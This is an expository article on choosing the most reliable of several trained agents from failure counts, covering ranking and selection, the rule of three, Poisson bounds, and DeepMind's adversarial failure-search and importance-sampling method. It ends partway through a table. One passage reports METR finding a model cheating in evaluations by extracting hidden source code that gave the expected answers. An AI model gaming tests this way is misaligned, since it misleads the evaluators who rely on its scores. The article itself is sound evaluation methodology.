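# Choosing the most reliable agent from a finite set by estimated failure rates

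## The choice to be made and what counts as a good one

Choosing the most reliable agent from a finite set means using a limited number of tests to find which of several trained systems, all able to do the same job, fails least often. Statisticians call the general problem ranking and selection, and began studying it around 1950 to find the best of several grains or drug treatments. Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called best-arm identification, named after the arms of slot machines. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) describes the two fields as having the same goal but making different assumptions about the data.

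The problem gets harder when failures are rare. In *Selecting the Safest Design in Rare Event Settings*, Bhattacharjee and Juneja ask how to find, among finitely many designs that can be simulated, the one with the smallest probability of catastrophic failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) studied the rare-failure problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* for agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error for reward.

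### Agents, runs and failure rates

Suppose a team trains a simulated robot to stand upright and saves a copy at regular intervals. Each saved copy, or checkpoint, is an agent, meaning a trained system whose behaviour stays fixed during testing. (Reinforcement learning papers also say "policy".) The team wants to deploy one of three candidates, checkpoints A, B and C. The most recent checkpoint may not be the most reliable, because reliability does not always rise steadily during training. In the fifty-checkpoint experiment of Uesato and colleagues, the last checkpoint would have been a poor choice.

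An agent includes both a network and the rule for choosing actions from the network's output. In the same paper's driving simulator, the agents crashed about half as often when they always took the action with the highest probability as when they sampled actions from the network's probabilities. A tester should therefore treat one network used in these two ways as two agents.

A run is one test of one agent from one starting situation, scored as failure or no failure. For the robot, the starting situation is a pose and a failure is a fall. Write *x* for the starting situation and *Z* for everything else that varies and that the tester can neither see nor control. The outcome *c(x, Z)* is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is then

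$$p = \mathbb{E}[c(X, Z)],$$

the average outcome when *X* comes from a stated distribution of situations. Its inverse, 1/*p*, is the agent's robustness, the expected number of runs until a failure. The budget is the number of runs the team can afford.

Let the true failure rates be 1/100,000 for A, 1/90,000 for B and 1/1,000 for C. The team doesn't know these numbers. The usual rule is to estimate each rate as

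$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{failures}}{\text{runs}}$$

and take the agent with the lowest estimate. Milton and Rizvi describe the version with equally many observations per candidate as the simplest form of one of the two classical approaches to selection. Uesato and colleagues use the same rule, and for agents with equal estimates they report the average result of picking among them at random.

This rule should work with a modest number of runs because ranking the candidates takes fewer samples than estimating their values, as Glynn and Juneja (2018) point out in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*. With *n* runs per candidate, the error of an estimate shrinks like 1/√*n*, while the probability of picking the wrong candidate falls exponentially in *n*. After 10,000 runs each, C will have failed about ten times and the team can drop it, even though the estimates for A and B are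 most likely both zero and therefore useless. However, how fast the probability of a wrong choice falls depends on the gap between the candidates, and the gap between A and B is tiny.

### Three things called a tie

People use "tie" for three different situations, and the right response to each is different.

Two agents may have equal true failure rates, and no amount of testing will break that tie. The tie does no harm. Hong and colleagues write that if several candidates share the best mean, choosing any of them counts as correct.

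Two agents can have equal estimated failure rates even when their true rates differ greatly. After 1,000 runs each, there is a 36% chance that A, B and C have all failed zero times, although C's true failure rate is a hundred times A's.

The estimates may also differ by less than chance would produce. Suppose A, B and C are expected to fail about 10, 11 and 1,000 times over a million runs each. C is easy to rule out. But A's count has a standard deviation of about 3, and the difference between A's and B's counts has a standard deviation of about 4.6, while the expected difference is only 1.1. B will therefore show fewer failures than A in 36% of such tests. The lowest-estimate rule picks a single winner whenever the counts differ, without indicating that the margin is noise.

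When failures are rare, tied estimates are usually tied at zero. An agent with failure rate *p* has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ of completing *n* runs without failing, which is close to e^(−*np*) for small *p*. The number of failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often a rare event occurs in many independent trials. Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023), in *Best Arm Identification in Rare Events*, use this approximation to speed up selection algorithms for advertising, where perhaps one viewer in a thousand clicks. Agent A has a 90% chance of no failures in 10,000 runs and a 37% chance in 100,000. An appendix to the DeepMind paper gives the same formula but wrongly states that the chance of no failures in 2/*p* runs is above one half. The formula gives 13.5%, and the chance falls to one half at about 0.7/*p* runs.

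So if the number of runs is much smaller than 1/*p*, an agent will almost certainly have no failures. At 10,000 runs each, A and B have the same number of failures 82% of the time, and almost all of those ties are at zero. At a million runs each, this falls to 8%. A candidate is unranked if we can't use the results to order it relative to others in this way. Many candidates can be unranked. In the DeepMind experiment, 36 of the 50 agents had never failed by the end of ordinary testing.

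At these budgets, the cases without a tie are hardly more informative, because a single chance failure usually decides them. With 10,000 runs each, A beats B outright about 9.6% of the time, and B beats A outright about 8.6% of the time.

### What to settle before the first run

The team has to decide what counts as a failure. For a robot this can be simple. Uesato and colleagues score a fall when the head drops below 0.7 metres, and a crash when the car touches a wall. For language models the decision can greatly change the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In some runs the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3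 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with those runs discarded, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

METR measured one model's ability, so its figures don't show a ranking changing. But if one candidate cheats more than another, their order can depend on how the tester scores cheating. A tester who decides this after seeing the results can pick the winner without meaning to.

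The distribution of situations matters just as much, since *p* is an average over it. Suppose driving agent D crashes once in 1,000 wet runs and never in dry ones, while agent E crashes once in 50,000 runs in any weather. If 1% of runs are wet, D's failure rate is 1/100,000 and D is twice as reliable as E. If 5% are wet, D's rate is 1/20,000 and E is the better choice. More testing won't settle which agent is more reliable until someone specifies the share of wet runs.

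Real test distributions contain choices of this kind that are easy to overlook. For the standing robot, Uesato and colleagues took starting poses from recorded runs of a separately trained agent. They left out the first ten seconds of each run and all runs that ended in a fall, so that standing would be possible from every starting pose. This is sensible, but it means that their failure rates are for poses from which another agent had stayed up.

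The decision may also need to allow for choosing no agent. The lowest-estimate rule always selects one, but even the best agent in the set may be too dangerous to use. The DeepMind paper gives the example of a self-driving car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If even the safest car causes more than one accident per 100 million miles, it does more harm than good, and the company should deploy none of them.

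In the checkpoint example, a limit of one failure per million runs would rule out A, B and C. The team could find C's faults in an afternoon, spend months separating A from B, and still choose an agent that fails ten times as often as the limit allows. An absolute limit is also harder to check than a ranking because, as Uesato and colleagues note, it takes at least 1/ε runs to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. An estimate of zero satisfies every limit, even if the true rate is too high. If there is a limit, the team should write it down before it favours an agent.

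### Scoring the choice

There are two standard ways to say how good a selection procedure is. One is the probability that it picks the best candidate, which the literature calls the probability of correct selection. The other is the expected opportunity cost. *Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Ranking and Selection Procedures* (2022) has the usual definition, the expected difference between the mean of the best candidate and the mean of the candidate picked. For failure rates, where low is good, the sign turns round:

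$$\text{expected opportunity cost} = \mathbb{E}[p_{\text{picked}}] - p_{\text{best}}.$$

The best agent's failure rate is fixed, so minimizing the expected gap between it and the picked agent's rate is the same as minimizing the picked agent's expected failure rate. Levin and Robbins (1981), in *Selecting the highest probability in binomial or multinomial trials*, similarly judged their procedures by the expected success probability of the option each one selected.

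Hong and colleagues contrast the two criteria by their loss functions. The probability of picking the best corresponds to a 0–1 loss, which treats every wrong pick as equally bad. Opportunity cost corresponds to a linear loss, equal to how much worse the pick is than the best agent. In the example, choosing B instead of A is as bad as choosing C under the 0–1 loss. Under the linear loss, choosing B adds 1.1 failures per million runs, while choosing C adds 990.

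The table applies the lowest-estimate rule to A, B and C, splitting ties at random and treating the failure counts as Poisson.

| Runs per agent | Probability of picking A | Expected failures per million runs of the agent picked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44% | 133 |
| 10,000 | 51% | 10.57 |
| 100,000 | 53% | 10.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 59% | 10.45 |

The best possible figure in the last column is 10. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 runs per agent removes nearly all the avoidable failures, because it rules out C. Going from 10,000 to a million takes a hundred times as many runs and prevents about one failure in eight million runs. Someone who looked only at the middle column would conclude that testing had barely begun to work, because even with the largest number of test runs, the choice between A and B is little better than a coin toss.

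The two scores can also rank procedures in opposite orders. Suppose one procedure picks A 95% of the time and C the other 5%, and another tosses a coin between A and B. The first is far more likely to pick the best agent, but its expected failure rate is about 60 per million runs, against fewer than 11 for the coin toss.

For a team that will deploy the agent it picks, the expected failure rate is the better guide, provided that failures do about equal damage, because it reflects how often users will encounter them. The probability of picking the best agent is the right score when the goal is to identify the best one, as in a study of which training method produces the most reliable agents.

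### The indifference ratio

The probability of picking the best agent can still be useful to a deployer if "best" allows some margin. This idea goes back to Bechhofer (1954), *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*. The conventional method then was to test whether all the means were equal, so an experimenter comparing grains could learn that their means differed and still not know which to plant. Bechhofer asked the experimenter to specify certain differences between the means and a desired probability of ranking correctly when those differences hold, which together determined the number of observations needed.

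Some such allowance is unavoidable because, as two means approach each other, the chance of picking the better one from a fixed number of samples falls towards one half. No fixed sample size can therefore guarantee a correct selection for every set of candidates. Hong and colleagues describe Bechhofer's parameter, usually written δ, as the smallest difference worth detecting. Candidates within δ of the best lie in the indifference zone.

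Sobel and Huyett (1957), in *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations*, extended the method to success-or-failure data, the kind that agent testing produces. The experimenter first chooses *d\**, a difference in success probability between the best process and the runner-up, and *P\**, the required probability of selecting the best process whenever the true difference is at least *d\**. Their tables give the smallest number of units to test per process, for 2, 3, 4 or 10 processes.

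The smallest *d\** in those tables is 0.05. A is an excellent agent and C is terrible by comparison, but they differ by only 0.00099, so all three checkpoints are interchangeable even at that *d\**.

The team could pick a smaller *d\**, but it would first need to know roughly how rare failures are. A difference of 1/10,000 is negligible between agents that fail a third of the time but would be enormous between agents like A and B. A ratio stays meaningful across a wider range of failure rates. Statisticians were already using ratios where they suited the quantity. *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Variances of Normal Populations* (Bechhofer and Sobel, 1954), for example, stated its conditions as ratios of variances.

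For failure rates, then, choose an indifference ratio *r* greater than 1 and call an agent good if

$$p \le r \cdot p_{\text{best}}.$$

With *r* = 1.5, B is a good choice and C is not, since B's failure rate is only 1.11 times A's. The right *r* depends on how much the agent will be used. Over a thousand runs in deployment, B would average about a thousandth of a failure more than A. Over a billion runs, it would average about 1,100 more failures, so a team expecting that much use may want *r* closer to 1.

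The weakness of a ratio is that it can be large even when both failure rates are negligible. An agent that fails once in a billion runs is three times worse than one that fails once in three billion, but for most purposes that difference isn't worth testing for. Combining a ratio with a difference solves this problem. Mulekar and Young (1994), in *Selection Using Difference and Ratio of Success Probabilities*, combined the two to choose the better of two populations with a related kind of count data, and found that this needed smaller samples than a procedure using only one of the measures.

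Bechhofer's classical guarantee applies when the best candidate beats every other candidate by the stated margin. With *r* = 1.5, A does not beat B by that margin, so a guarantee of this kind doesn't apply to these candidates, and the team has no assurance even that the procedure will avoid C. Hong and colleagues report that researchers have found counterexamples to the idea that a procedure with the classical guarantee will still pick a good candidate in such cases. The team should ask for a high probability of good selection, meaning a high probability of picking some agent inside the indifference zone, whatever the true rates are. This matters here because checkpoints from one training run are likely to include agents with similar failure rates.

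Good selection is also usually easier. With many candidates, finding the single best may be prohibitively difficult while finding a good one is not, according to *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (2023). The difference appears even with three candidates. With *r* = 1.5, the lowest-estimate rule picks a good checkpoint 88% of the time after 1,000 runs each. After 10,000 runs each, it picks a good checkpoint more than 99.99% of the time but picks A only 51% of the time.

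## How many runs it takes to rank the candidates

Counting failures cannot rank two agents until at least one of them has failed. The number of runs needed therefore depends on how often the candidates fail and how many failures it takes to tell a worse agent from an unlucky one.

### How long an agent can go without failing

An agent that fails each run with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of no failures in *n* independent runs. When *p* is small, this is about e^(−*np*), because the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The chance then depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of failures. It is about 37% when one failure is expected and 5% when three are.

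| Failure rate | Chance of no failure in 10,000 runs | Chance of no failure in 100,000 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | under 0.01% | practically zero | 3,000 |
| 1/10,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1/30,000 | 72% | 4% | 90,000 |
| 1/110,000 | 91% | 40% | 330,000 |

The last row has the failure rate of the median humanoid agent in Uesato and colleagues' failure-search experiment. They note that random testing would need more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one fall, while training the agent took fewer than 300,000. Testing at that length is slow even in simulation. They report 8 million humanoid runs in 231 CPU-days, or about 35,000 per CPU-day, so testing one agent for 330,000 runs would take nine and a half CPU-days and be expected to produce three falls.

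All of this assumes that each run is a fresh draw. If the starting pose determines whether the robot falls, and the tester repeats 1,000 poses ten times each, the 10,000 runs carry no more information than 1,000 would. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 90% chance of showing no failures, instead of 37%. Uesato and colleagues avoided this by drawing from a pool of about 60 million poses, which made repeats unlikely.

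### The rule of three

Once the test is over, the tester knows *n* and wants to learn something about *p*. If the agent has never failed, a failure rate of zero fits the result best, but plenty of higher rates fit it well enough. To find the highest plausible rate, set the chance of a clean record to 5% and solve for *p*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

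If an agent completes *n* runs without a failure, 3/*n* is a 95% upper limit on its failure rate, because an agent with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of *n* runs. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the limit is about 1 in 3,300. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/*n*.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The usual textbook interval, an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, is useless here because the estimated standard error is also zero. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) traces the rule to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit and shows that no other popular frequentist method leads to it.

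The rule is accurate even for small samples. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) report in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that with 20 trials it gives an upper limit of 15%, compared with an exact value of 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury. The upper limit for such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series, so the smaller series provided almost no evidence about safety.

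Tuyl and colleagues describe an incorrect extension of the rule that treats three as a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in future trials. If the true failure rate were 3/*n*, the next *n* runs would contain three failures on average, and more than three about 35% of the time.

The more serious problem for choosing between agents is that the rule can't rank those that never fail. If fifty candidates each get 10,000 runs, all those without a failure get the same upper limit. If some get more runs than others, their limits differ, but only because of the amount of testing. An agent with 10,000 runs and no failures gets one-fifth the limit of an agent with 2,000, even if the second is more reliable. Eypasch and colleagues similarly warn that a higher upper limit from a small surgical series doesn't mean the operation is riskier.

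Even when one option's failure rate is known exactly, it can take many runs to tell whether a new option is better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which an established X-ray contrast dye causes a serious reaction in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167 patients. The new dye's best-fitting risk is zero, which favours switching, but its upper limit is 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's risk, which favours staying. The 167 patients are little help either way, because a dye exactly as risky as the old one would cause no reactions in that many patients 78% of the time. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to bring the upper limit down to the old dye's risk.

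Comparing one agent's estimated failure rate with another's upper limit can reverse their ranking. Suppose agent F fails once in 20,000 runs and agent G never fails in 20,000. A cautious tester might record 1/20,000 for F, its estimated failure rate, and 3/20,000 for G, its 95% upper limit by the rule of three. G then looks three times worse than F, although it failed less often in the same number of runs. F's 95% upper limit is about 4.7/20,000, so comparing the two limits favours G. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises this problem for medical decisions, where people who use the rule to compare treatments may mix methods and reach incoherent assessments.

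### How many candidates stay unranked

The formula for one agent extends easily to a whole set. The expected number of candidates with no failures is the sum of their individual chances:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{candidates with no failures}] = \sum_i (1-p_i)^n.$$

In an invented set of fifty agents, ten are weak and fail once in 1,000 runs, twenty are middling and fail once in 30,000, and twenty are strong and fail once in 110,000.

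| Runs per agent | Weak agents with no failures | Middling | Strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 42.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 18.3 | 32.6 |
| 30,000 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 22.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| 300,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

After 10,000 runs each, or half a million in total, about 33 of the fifty agents have no failures, and the lowest-estimate rule picks among them at random. If the agents' results are independent, the standard deviation of the number without failures is about 2.4, so the 36 unranked agents in the DeepMind experiment would be unsurprising for such a set. The real agents may have had different failure rates, since many other mixtures would give a similar count.

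The expected number of unranked agents stays at 33 even if the agents' results are not independent, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. If the team tests every agent on the same 10,000 poses, an unusually easy batch will make all the agents look more reliable, so the number of unranked agents will vary more from one test to the next.

The tied group improves with more testing. Before any tests, an agent picked at random from the fifty has an expected failure rate of about 1 in 4,600, nearly all of it due to the weak agents. After 10,000 runs each, an agent picked at random from those with no failures has an expected failure rate of about 1 in 50,000. No weak agents remain in the tied group by then, but the middling ones still make up 44% of it, compared with half of the forty stronger agents at the start. Removing them takes far more testing. After 100,000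 runs each, they make up about 8% of the group, and the expected failure rate is about 1 in 90,000.

### How many failures separate two agents

If two agents have the same failure rate and get the same number of runs, each failure is equally likely to come from either agent. With three failures, the chance that all of them come from the second agent is (1/2)³, or 1/8. With four it is 1/16, and with five it is 1/32, or 3.1%. So if the first agent has no failures, the second must have at least five to meet the usual 5% standard for evidence that it is worse.

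This calculation is one-sided, so it applies only if the tester suspected the second agent before seeing any results. A tester who decides to test whichever agent failed more after seeing the results must double the probability, because the split could have gone the other way. A split of five to none then has a probability of 1/16, and a split of six to none is needed to get below 5%.

When both agents fail, the coin-toss argument still works. The table gives the smallest one-sided splits that meet the 5% standard.

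| Failures of the agent that looks better | Failures the other agent needs | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the rates are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 9 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 10 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 13 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 20 | 4.9% |

The more failures a tester observes, the smaller the ratio between failure rates they can detect. If the better agent has failed once, the other must fail seven times as often for the tester to tell the two apart, but twice as often is enough once the better agent has failed ten times.

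The table does not include the number of runs. When failures are rare, five failures to none is equally good evidence against equal rates whether each agent had 1,000 runs or a million. The number of runs affects the estimates of the two rates, but the comparison between the agents depends on how the failures are divided between them.

A team choosing an agent may not need to rule out equal rates at all, because a wrong pick between equal agents costs nothing. What it wants to know is which of two different agents is the worse one. Suppose the team knows that one agent fails *r* times as often as the other, and at the start thinks it equally likely to be either. Each failure by the second agent multiplies the odds that the second agent is worse by *r*, and each failure by the first divides them by *r*. The clean runs cancel out because both agents have the same number of runs. The odds that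 the second agent is worse are therefore

$$r^{\,(\text{failures of second}) - (\text{failures of first})}.$$

With *r* = 3, a single failure gives odds of 3 to 1 that the agent that failed is the less reliable one, and a lead of three failures gives 27 to 1, or 96%. Three failures to none is weak evidence against equal rates, but strong evidence about the order of two agents known to differ threefold. When the ratio is close to 1, the same lead is much weaker evidence. For checkpoints A and B, where B fails 1.11 times as often as A, a lead of three gives odds of less than 1.4 to 1, and reaching 19 to 1 would take a lead of 28.

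This calculation's weakness is that it relies on an assumed ratio. A team that assumes *r* = 3 when the true ratio is 1.2 will be far too confident about the order, although a wrong order does less harm when the candidates are this close.

### From failures to runs

We still need to find how many runs will probably produce a sufficient lead. Suppose the better agent has failure rate *p*, the worse one has failure rate *rp*, and each gets *n* runs. Their failure counts *X* and *Y* are then approximately Poisson, with means *np* and *rnp*. The test fails to rank them correctly if *X* ≥ *Y*, that is, if the counts are tied or the better agent has failed more often.

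A standard technique called a Chernoff bound limits the probability of this. For any number *z* of at least 1, the quantity *z* raised to the power *X* − *Y* is at least 1 whenever *X* ≥ *Y*, and is never negative. The probability that *X* ≥ *Y* therefore cannot exceed its average value, which for independent Poisson counts is

$$\mathbb{E}[z^{X-Y}] = \exp\!\left(np(z-1) + rnp\left(\tfrac{1}{z}-1\right)\right).$$

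The tightest bound comes from the *z* that makes this smallest. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives 1 − *r*/*z*² = 0, so *z* = √*r*. Substituting it back gives

$$P(\text{wrong or tied order}) \le e^{-np(\sqrt{r}-1)^2}.$$

For a 5% chance of error, the exponent has to reach −3, as in the rule of three. With *r* = 3, (√3 − 1)² is 0.536, so each agent needs enough runs for the better one to fail 5.6 times on average. If the better agent's failure rate is 1/110,000, that means about 615,000 runs per agent.

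The bound is conservative. Summing the Poisson probabilities directly shows that about 333,000 runs per agent reduce the chance of a wrong or tied order to 5%, and 615,000 reduce it to about 1%. With 10,000 runs each, the same two agents are ranked correctly 22% of the time, incorrectly 7% of the time, and tied 71% of the time.

The Poisson approximation introduces little error when failures are rare. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that it becomes exact in the limit as the events get rarer. In their experiments, a selection algorithm that used a Poisson approximation ran 6 to 12 times faster than the method it simplified but needed 1% to 13% more samples.

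The required number of runs depends heavily on the ratio. The table uses the bound with a 5% chance of error.

| Ratio *r* | Expected failures, better agent | Expected failures, worse agent | Runs per agent if the better one fails once in 110,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59 | 89 | 6.5 million |
| 2 | 17 | 35 | 1.9 million |
| 3 | 5.6 | 17 | 615,000 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 6.4 | 70,000 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 3.7 | 4,100 |

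At the bottom of the table, where the ratio is largest, the better agent will almost certainly not fail, so the test only has to run long enough for the worse one to fail. As the ratio grows, the worse agent's expected number of failures drops towards three, as in the rule of three. At the top, both agents fail many times and the tester has to distinguish two similar counts. When the ratio is close to 1, halving its excess over 1 (from 1.2 to 1.1, for example) roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

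This explains why checkpoints A and B were so hard to separate. Their failure rates differ by a ratio of only 1.11, so the bound requires about 1,000 expected failures from A, or roughly 100 million runs of each agent. A direct calculation roughly halves both numbers. A sensible indifference ratio would be larger than 1.11, so the team shouldn't try to separate the two.

The first three columns of the table apply at any low failure rate. Two agents that fail once and three times in 1,000 runs need about 5,600 runs each. Agents that fail 110 times less often need 615,000 runs each for the same assurance. The expected failure counts are 5.6 and 17 in both cases. The number of runs alone therefore doesn't show whether a ranking is reliable, since 100,000 runs per agent is far more than the first pair needs but too few for the second.

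Ranking two agents also doesn't take many fewer runs than roughly estimating the failure rate of one. To estimate a failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 4.7 expected failures, enough to make fewer than two failures unlikely. For an agent that fails once in 110,000 runs, that takes about 520,000 runs. Uesato and colleagues found a figure of 510,000 by repeated simulation. Ranking two agents whose failure rates differ threefold takes 333,000 runs of each. Ranking takes far fewer runs than estimation only if the estimate must be precise or the candidates' failure rates differ by much more than a factor of three.

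To plan a test with the bound, the team needs a value for *p*, which is one of the things the test is meant to estimate. Glynn and Juneja describe this difficulty for selection problems in general. If the chance of a wrong selection is at most e^(−*nI*), then *n* = ln(1/δ)/*I* runs per candidate keep it at or below δ, but *I* is usually unknown and has to be estimated from the data. Here *I* is *p*(√*r* − 1)². The team chooses *r*, its indifference ratio, but guessing *p* ten times too high makes the test ten times too short. Planning for a number of failures is safer than planning for a number of runs, and it leads to rules for stopping early or giving the candidates unequal budgets.

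Glynn and Juneja also prove that, for broad classes of measurements with no upper limit, no procedure can guarantee a small chance of wrong selection with a finite expected number of samples, because a very rare and very large value could always change the order of the candidates. Counting failures avoids this problem because each run scores either 0 or 1. The problem could arise if the team scored each failure by the damage done and could put no ceiling on that damage.

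With more candidates, there are more agents to test, and each needs more runs because any of the rivals might tie or beat the best agent by luck. The chance that at least one does is at most the sum of the chances for each rival. With one best agent and 49 rivals that each fail three times as often, the sum of the bounds on those chances falls to 5% when the best agent has an expected 12.9 failures, against 5.6 with a single rival. If the best agent fails once in 110,000 runs on average, each agent needs 1.4 million runs, or about 71 million in all. This would take about 2,000 CPU-days at the speed that Uesato and colleagues report for their simulated humanoid.

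## A worked case: fifty humanoid agents and a learned failure predictor

Uesato and colleagues faced this problem with fifty agents and about half a million runs, less than 1% of the 71 million in the last calculation. They trained one agent to keep a simulated human body standing and saved fifty copies of it at even intervals during training, which ran for about 275,000 episodes and took eight hours on 32 processors. They then applied the lowest-estimate rule to two sets of failure rates, one estimated by direct sampling and the other from runs that a learned failure predictor had steered towards difficult poses. They repeated each procedure five times with different random seeds.

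### What direct sampling achieved

Uesato and colleagues report that many of the fifty agents were still about equally likely to be chosen at the end of direct sampling, because the rule picks among tied agents at random. Half a million runs were too few to separate them.

The paper gives the budget as 500,000 episodes. This is probably the total for all fifty agents, or 10,000 runs each, since every agent received the same amount of computing. A budget of 500,000 runs per agent is hardly possible. When Uesato and colleagues later ran each agent 160,000 times, 48 of the fifty failed at least once, so direct sampling with 500,000 runs each could not have left many of them tied.

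In the median repetition, the agent picked by direct sampling failed about once in 30,000 runs. The last checkpoint failed about once in 50,000 runs. On these figures, a team would have done better to deploy the last checkpoint without testing than to run half a million tests and deploy the agent picked by direct sampling.

### Learning from weaker agents

The solution is to test more often from poses where the agent is likely to fall. This requires knowing which poses those are, and tests of a reliable agent provide almost no information about that. If an agent fails once in 110,000 runs, 110,000 tests will produce about one failure, which is not enough to train a useful predictor.

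Uesato and colleagues took their examples from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell more often. The training log already contained the starting pose of every episode and whether it ended in a fall, so these examples cost nothing extra. From the log they trained a failure predictor *f*, which approximates

$$f_*(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1),$$

the probability that the agent fails when it starts from situation *x*. (Their name for *f* is the adversarial value function, or AVF.)

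They discarded the start of the log because an untrained agent falls from nearly every pose, so its falls are little help in identifying which poses are hard. For the humanoid, they kept the last 200,000 episodes. The predictor also took as input how far the agent's training had progressed and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to its actions. They could therefore use one predictor for all fifty checkpoints, with a different progress value for each.

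For the humanoid, the predictor works by looking up similar cases. Given a new pose, it finds the 32 most similar poses in the log and gives each a weight *w* that is larger for closer matches. Its prediction is

$$f(x) = \frac{b + \sum_{\text{failures}} w_i}{2b + \sum_{\text{all}} w_i},$$

where *b* is a small number learned in training. If the 32 neighbours are close and none of them ended in a fall, the prediction is low but never zero. If nothing in the log resembles the new pose, all the weights are close to zero and the prediction is about one half. A half is enormous for an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs, so an unfamiliar pose gets a high priority for testing, which is what a cautious tester would want. Training this predictor took 50 minutes on one graphics processor.

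In a separate experiment, Uesato and colleagues used the predictor to search for failures. For each test, they drew 10,000 poses and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. The median humanoid agent then needed 33 runs per failure, against 110,000 with direct sampling. Direct sampling took 77 hours to find one failure, while the guided search took six minutes, or 76 minutes including the time to train the predictor. Drawing 100,000 poses for each test reduced the median from 33 runs to 11, while drawing only 1,000 raised it to 173. Larger draws kept reducing the number of runs needed, so the predictor was ranking poses usefully even among the hardest of 100,000.

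The predictor also generalised beyond the falls in its training data. When Uesato and colleagues reran the poses from which the agent had fallen during training, the median humanoid agent needed about 10,000 runs to fail. The reruns produced no failures in one of the five humanoid trials and in all five driving trials.

### Turning hard tests into a failure rate

Counting failures on hand-picked poses isn't enough to rank two agents. If agent A falls once in 33 runs on its hardest poses and agent B falls once in 50 on its own, which agent is better also depends on how often those poses come up. Importance sampling accounts for this. The tester runs the agent more often from risky poses, then weights each failure to correct for the oversampling.

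The procedure has one adjustable number, α, between 0 and 1:

1. Draw a starting pose *x* from the stated distribution.
2. Accept it with probability *f(x)*^α. Otherwise discard it and draw again.
3. Run the agent from the accepted pose. If it fails, add 1/*f(x)*^α to a running total *S*.
4. After *T* runs, draw a separate, much larger batch of poses and average *f(x)*^α over them without running the agent. Call this average *N̂*.

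The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\hat{N} S}{T}.$$

Discarded poses add almost no time, because drawing a pose and running the predictor on it is far faster than simulating a robot. The tester simulates only the *T* accepted poses.

To see why the estimate is right on average, write *p_X(x)* for the density of the stated distribution and *N* for the true average of *f(X)*^α, which is also the share of drawn poses that the tester accepts. Accepted poses follow the proposal distribution

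$$q(x) = \frac{f(x)^\alpha \, p_X(x)}{N}.$$

A run from pose *x* fails with probability *f*\*(*x*), and a failure contributes *N*/*f(x)*^α to the estimate. The average contribution of one run is therefore

$$\int \frac{N}{f(x)^\alpha}\, f_*(x)\, \frac{f(x)^\alpha\, p_X(x)}{N}\, dx = \int f_*(x)\, p_X(x)\, dx = p.$$

Both *f(x)*^α and *N* cancel. The tester uses *N̂* in place of *N*. Because *N̂* comes from a separate batch, its errors are unrelated to *S*, so the product is still correct on average.

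The cancellation holds for any *f*, even a very bad one, provided *f* is above zero wherever the agent can fail. A bad predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change its average. Multiplying *f* by a constant doesn't change the proposal distribution, so the predictor only has to get the relative risk of different poses roughly right. This is useful here because a predictor trained on weaker agents will tend to exaggerate the risk for a stronger one.

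### Why the square root

Testing each pose in proportion to its risk (α = 1) is a poor choice even when the predictor is perfect.

Suppose 1% of poses are hard and the agent falls from them once in 100 runs, while the other 99% are easy and it falls from them once in a million runs. Its failure rate is about 1 in 9,900, and 99% of its falls are from hard poses. The table assumes that *f* is exact.

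| α | Share of runs from hard poses | Failures per 10,000 runs | Variance of the estimate, compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct sampling) | 1% | 1 | 100% |
| 1/4 | 9% | 9 | 12% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 50 | 4% |
| 3/4 | 91% | 91 | 12% |
| 1 | 99% | 99 | 100% |

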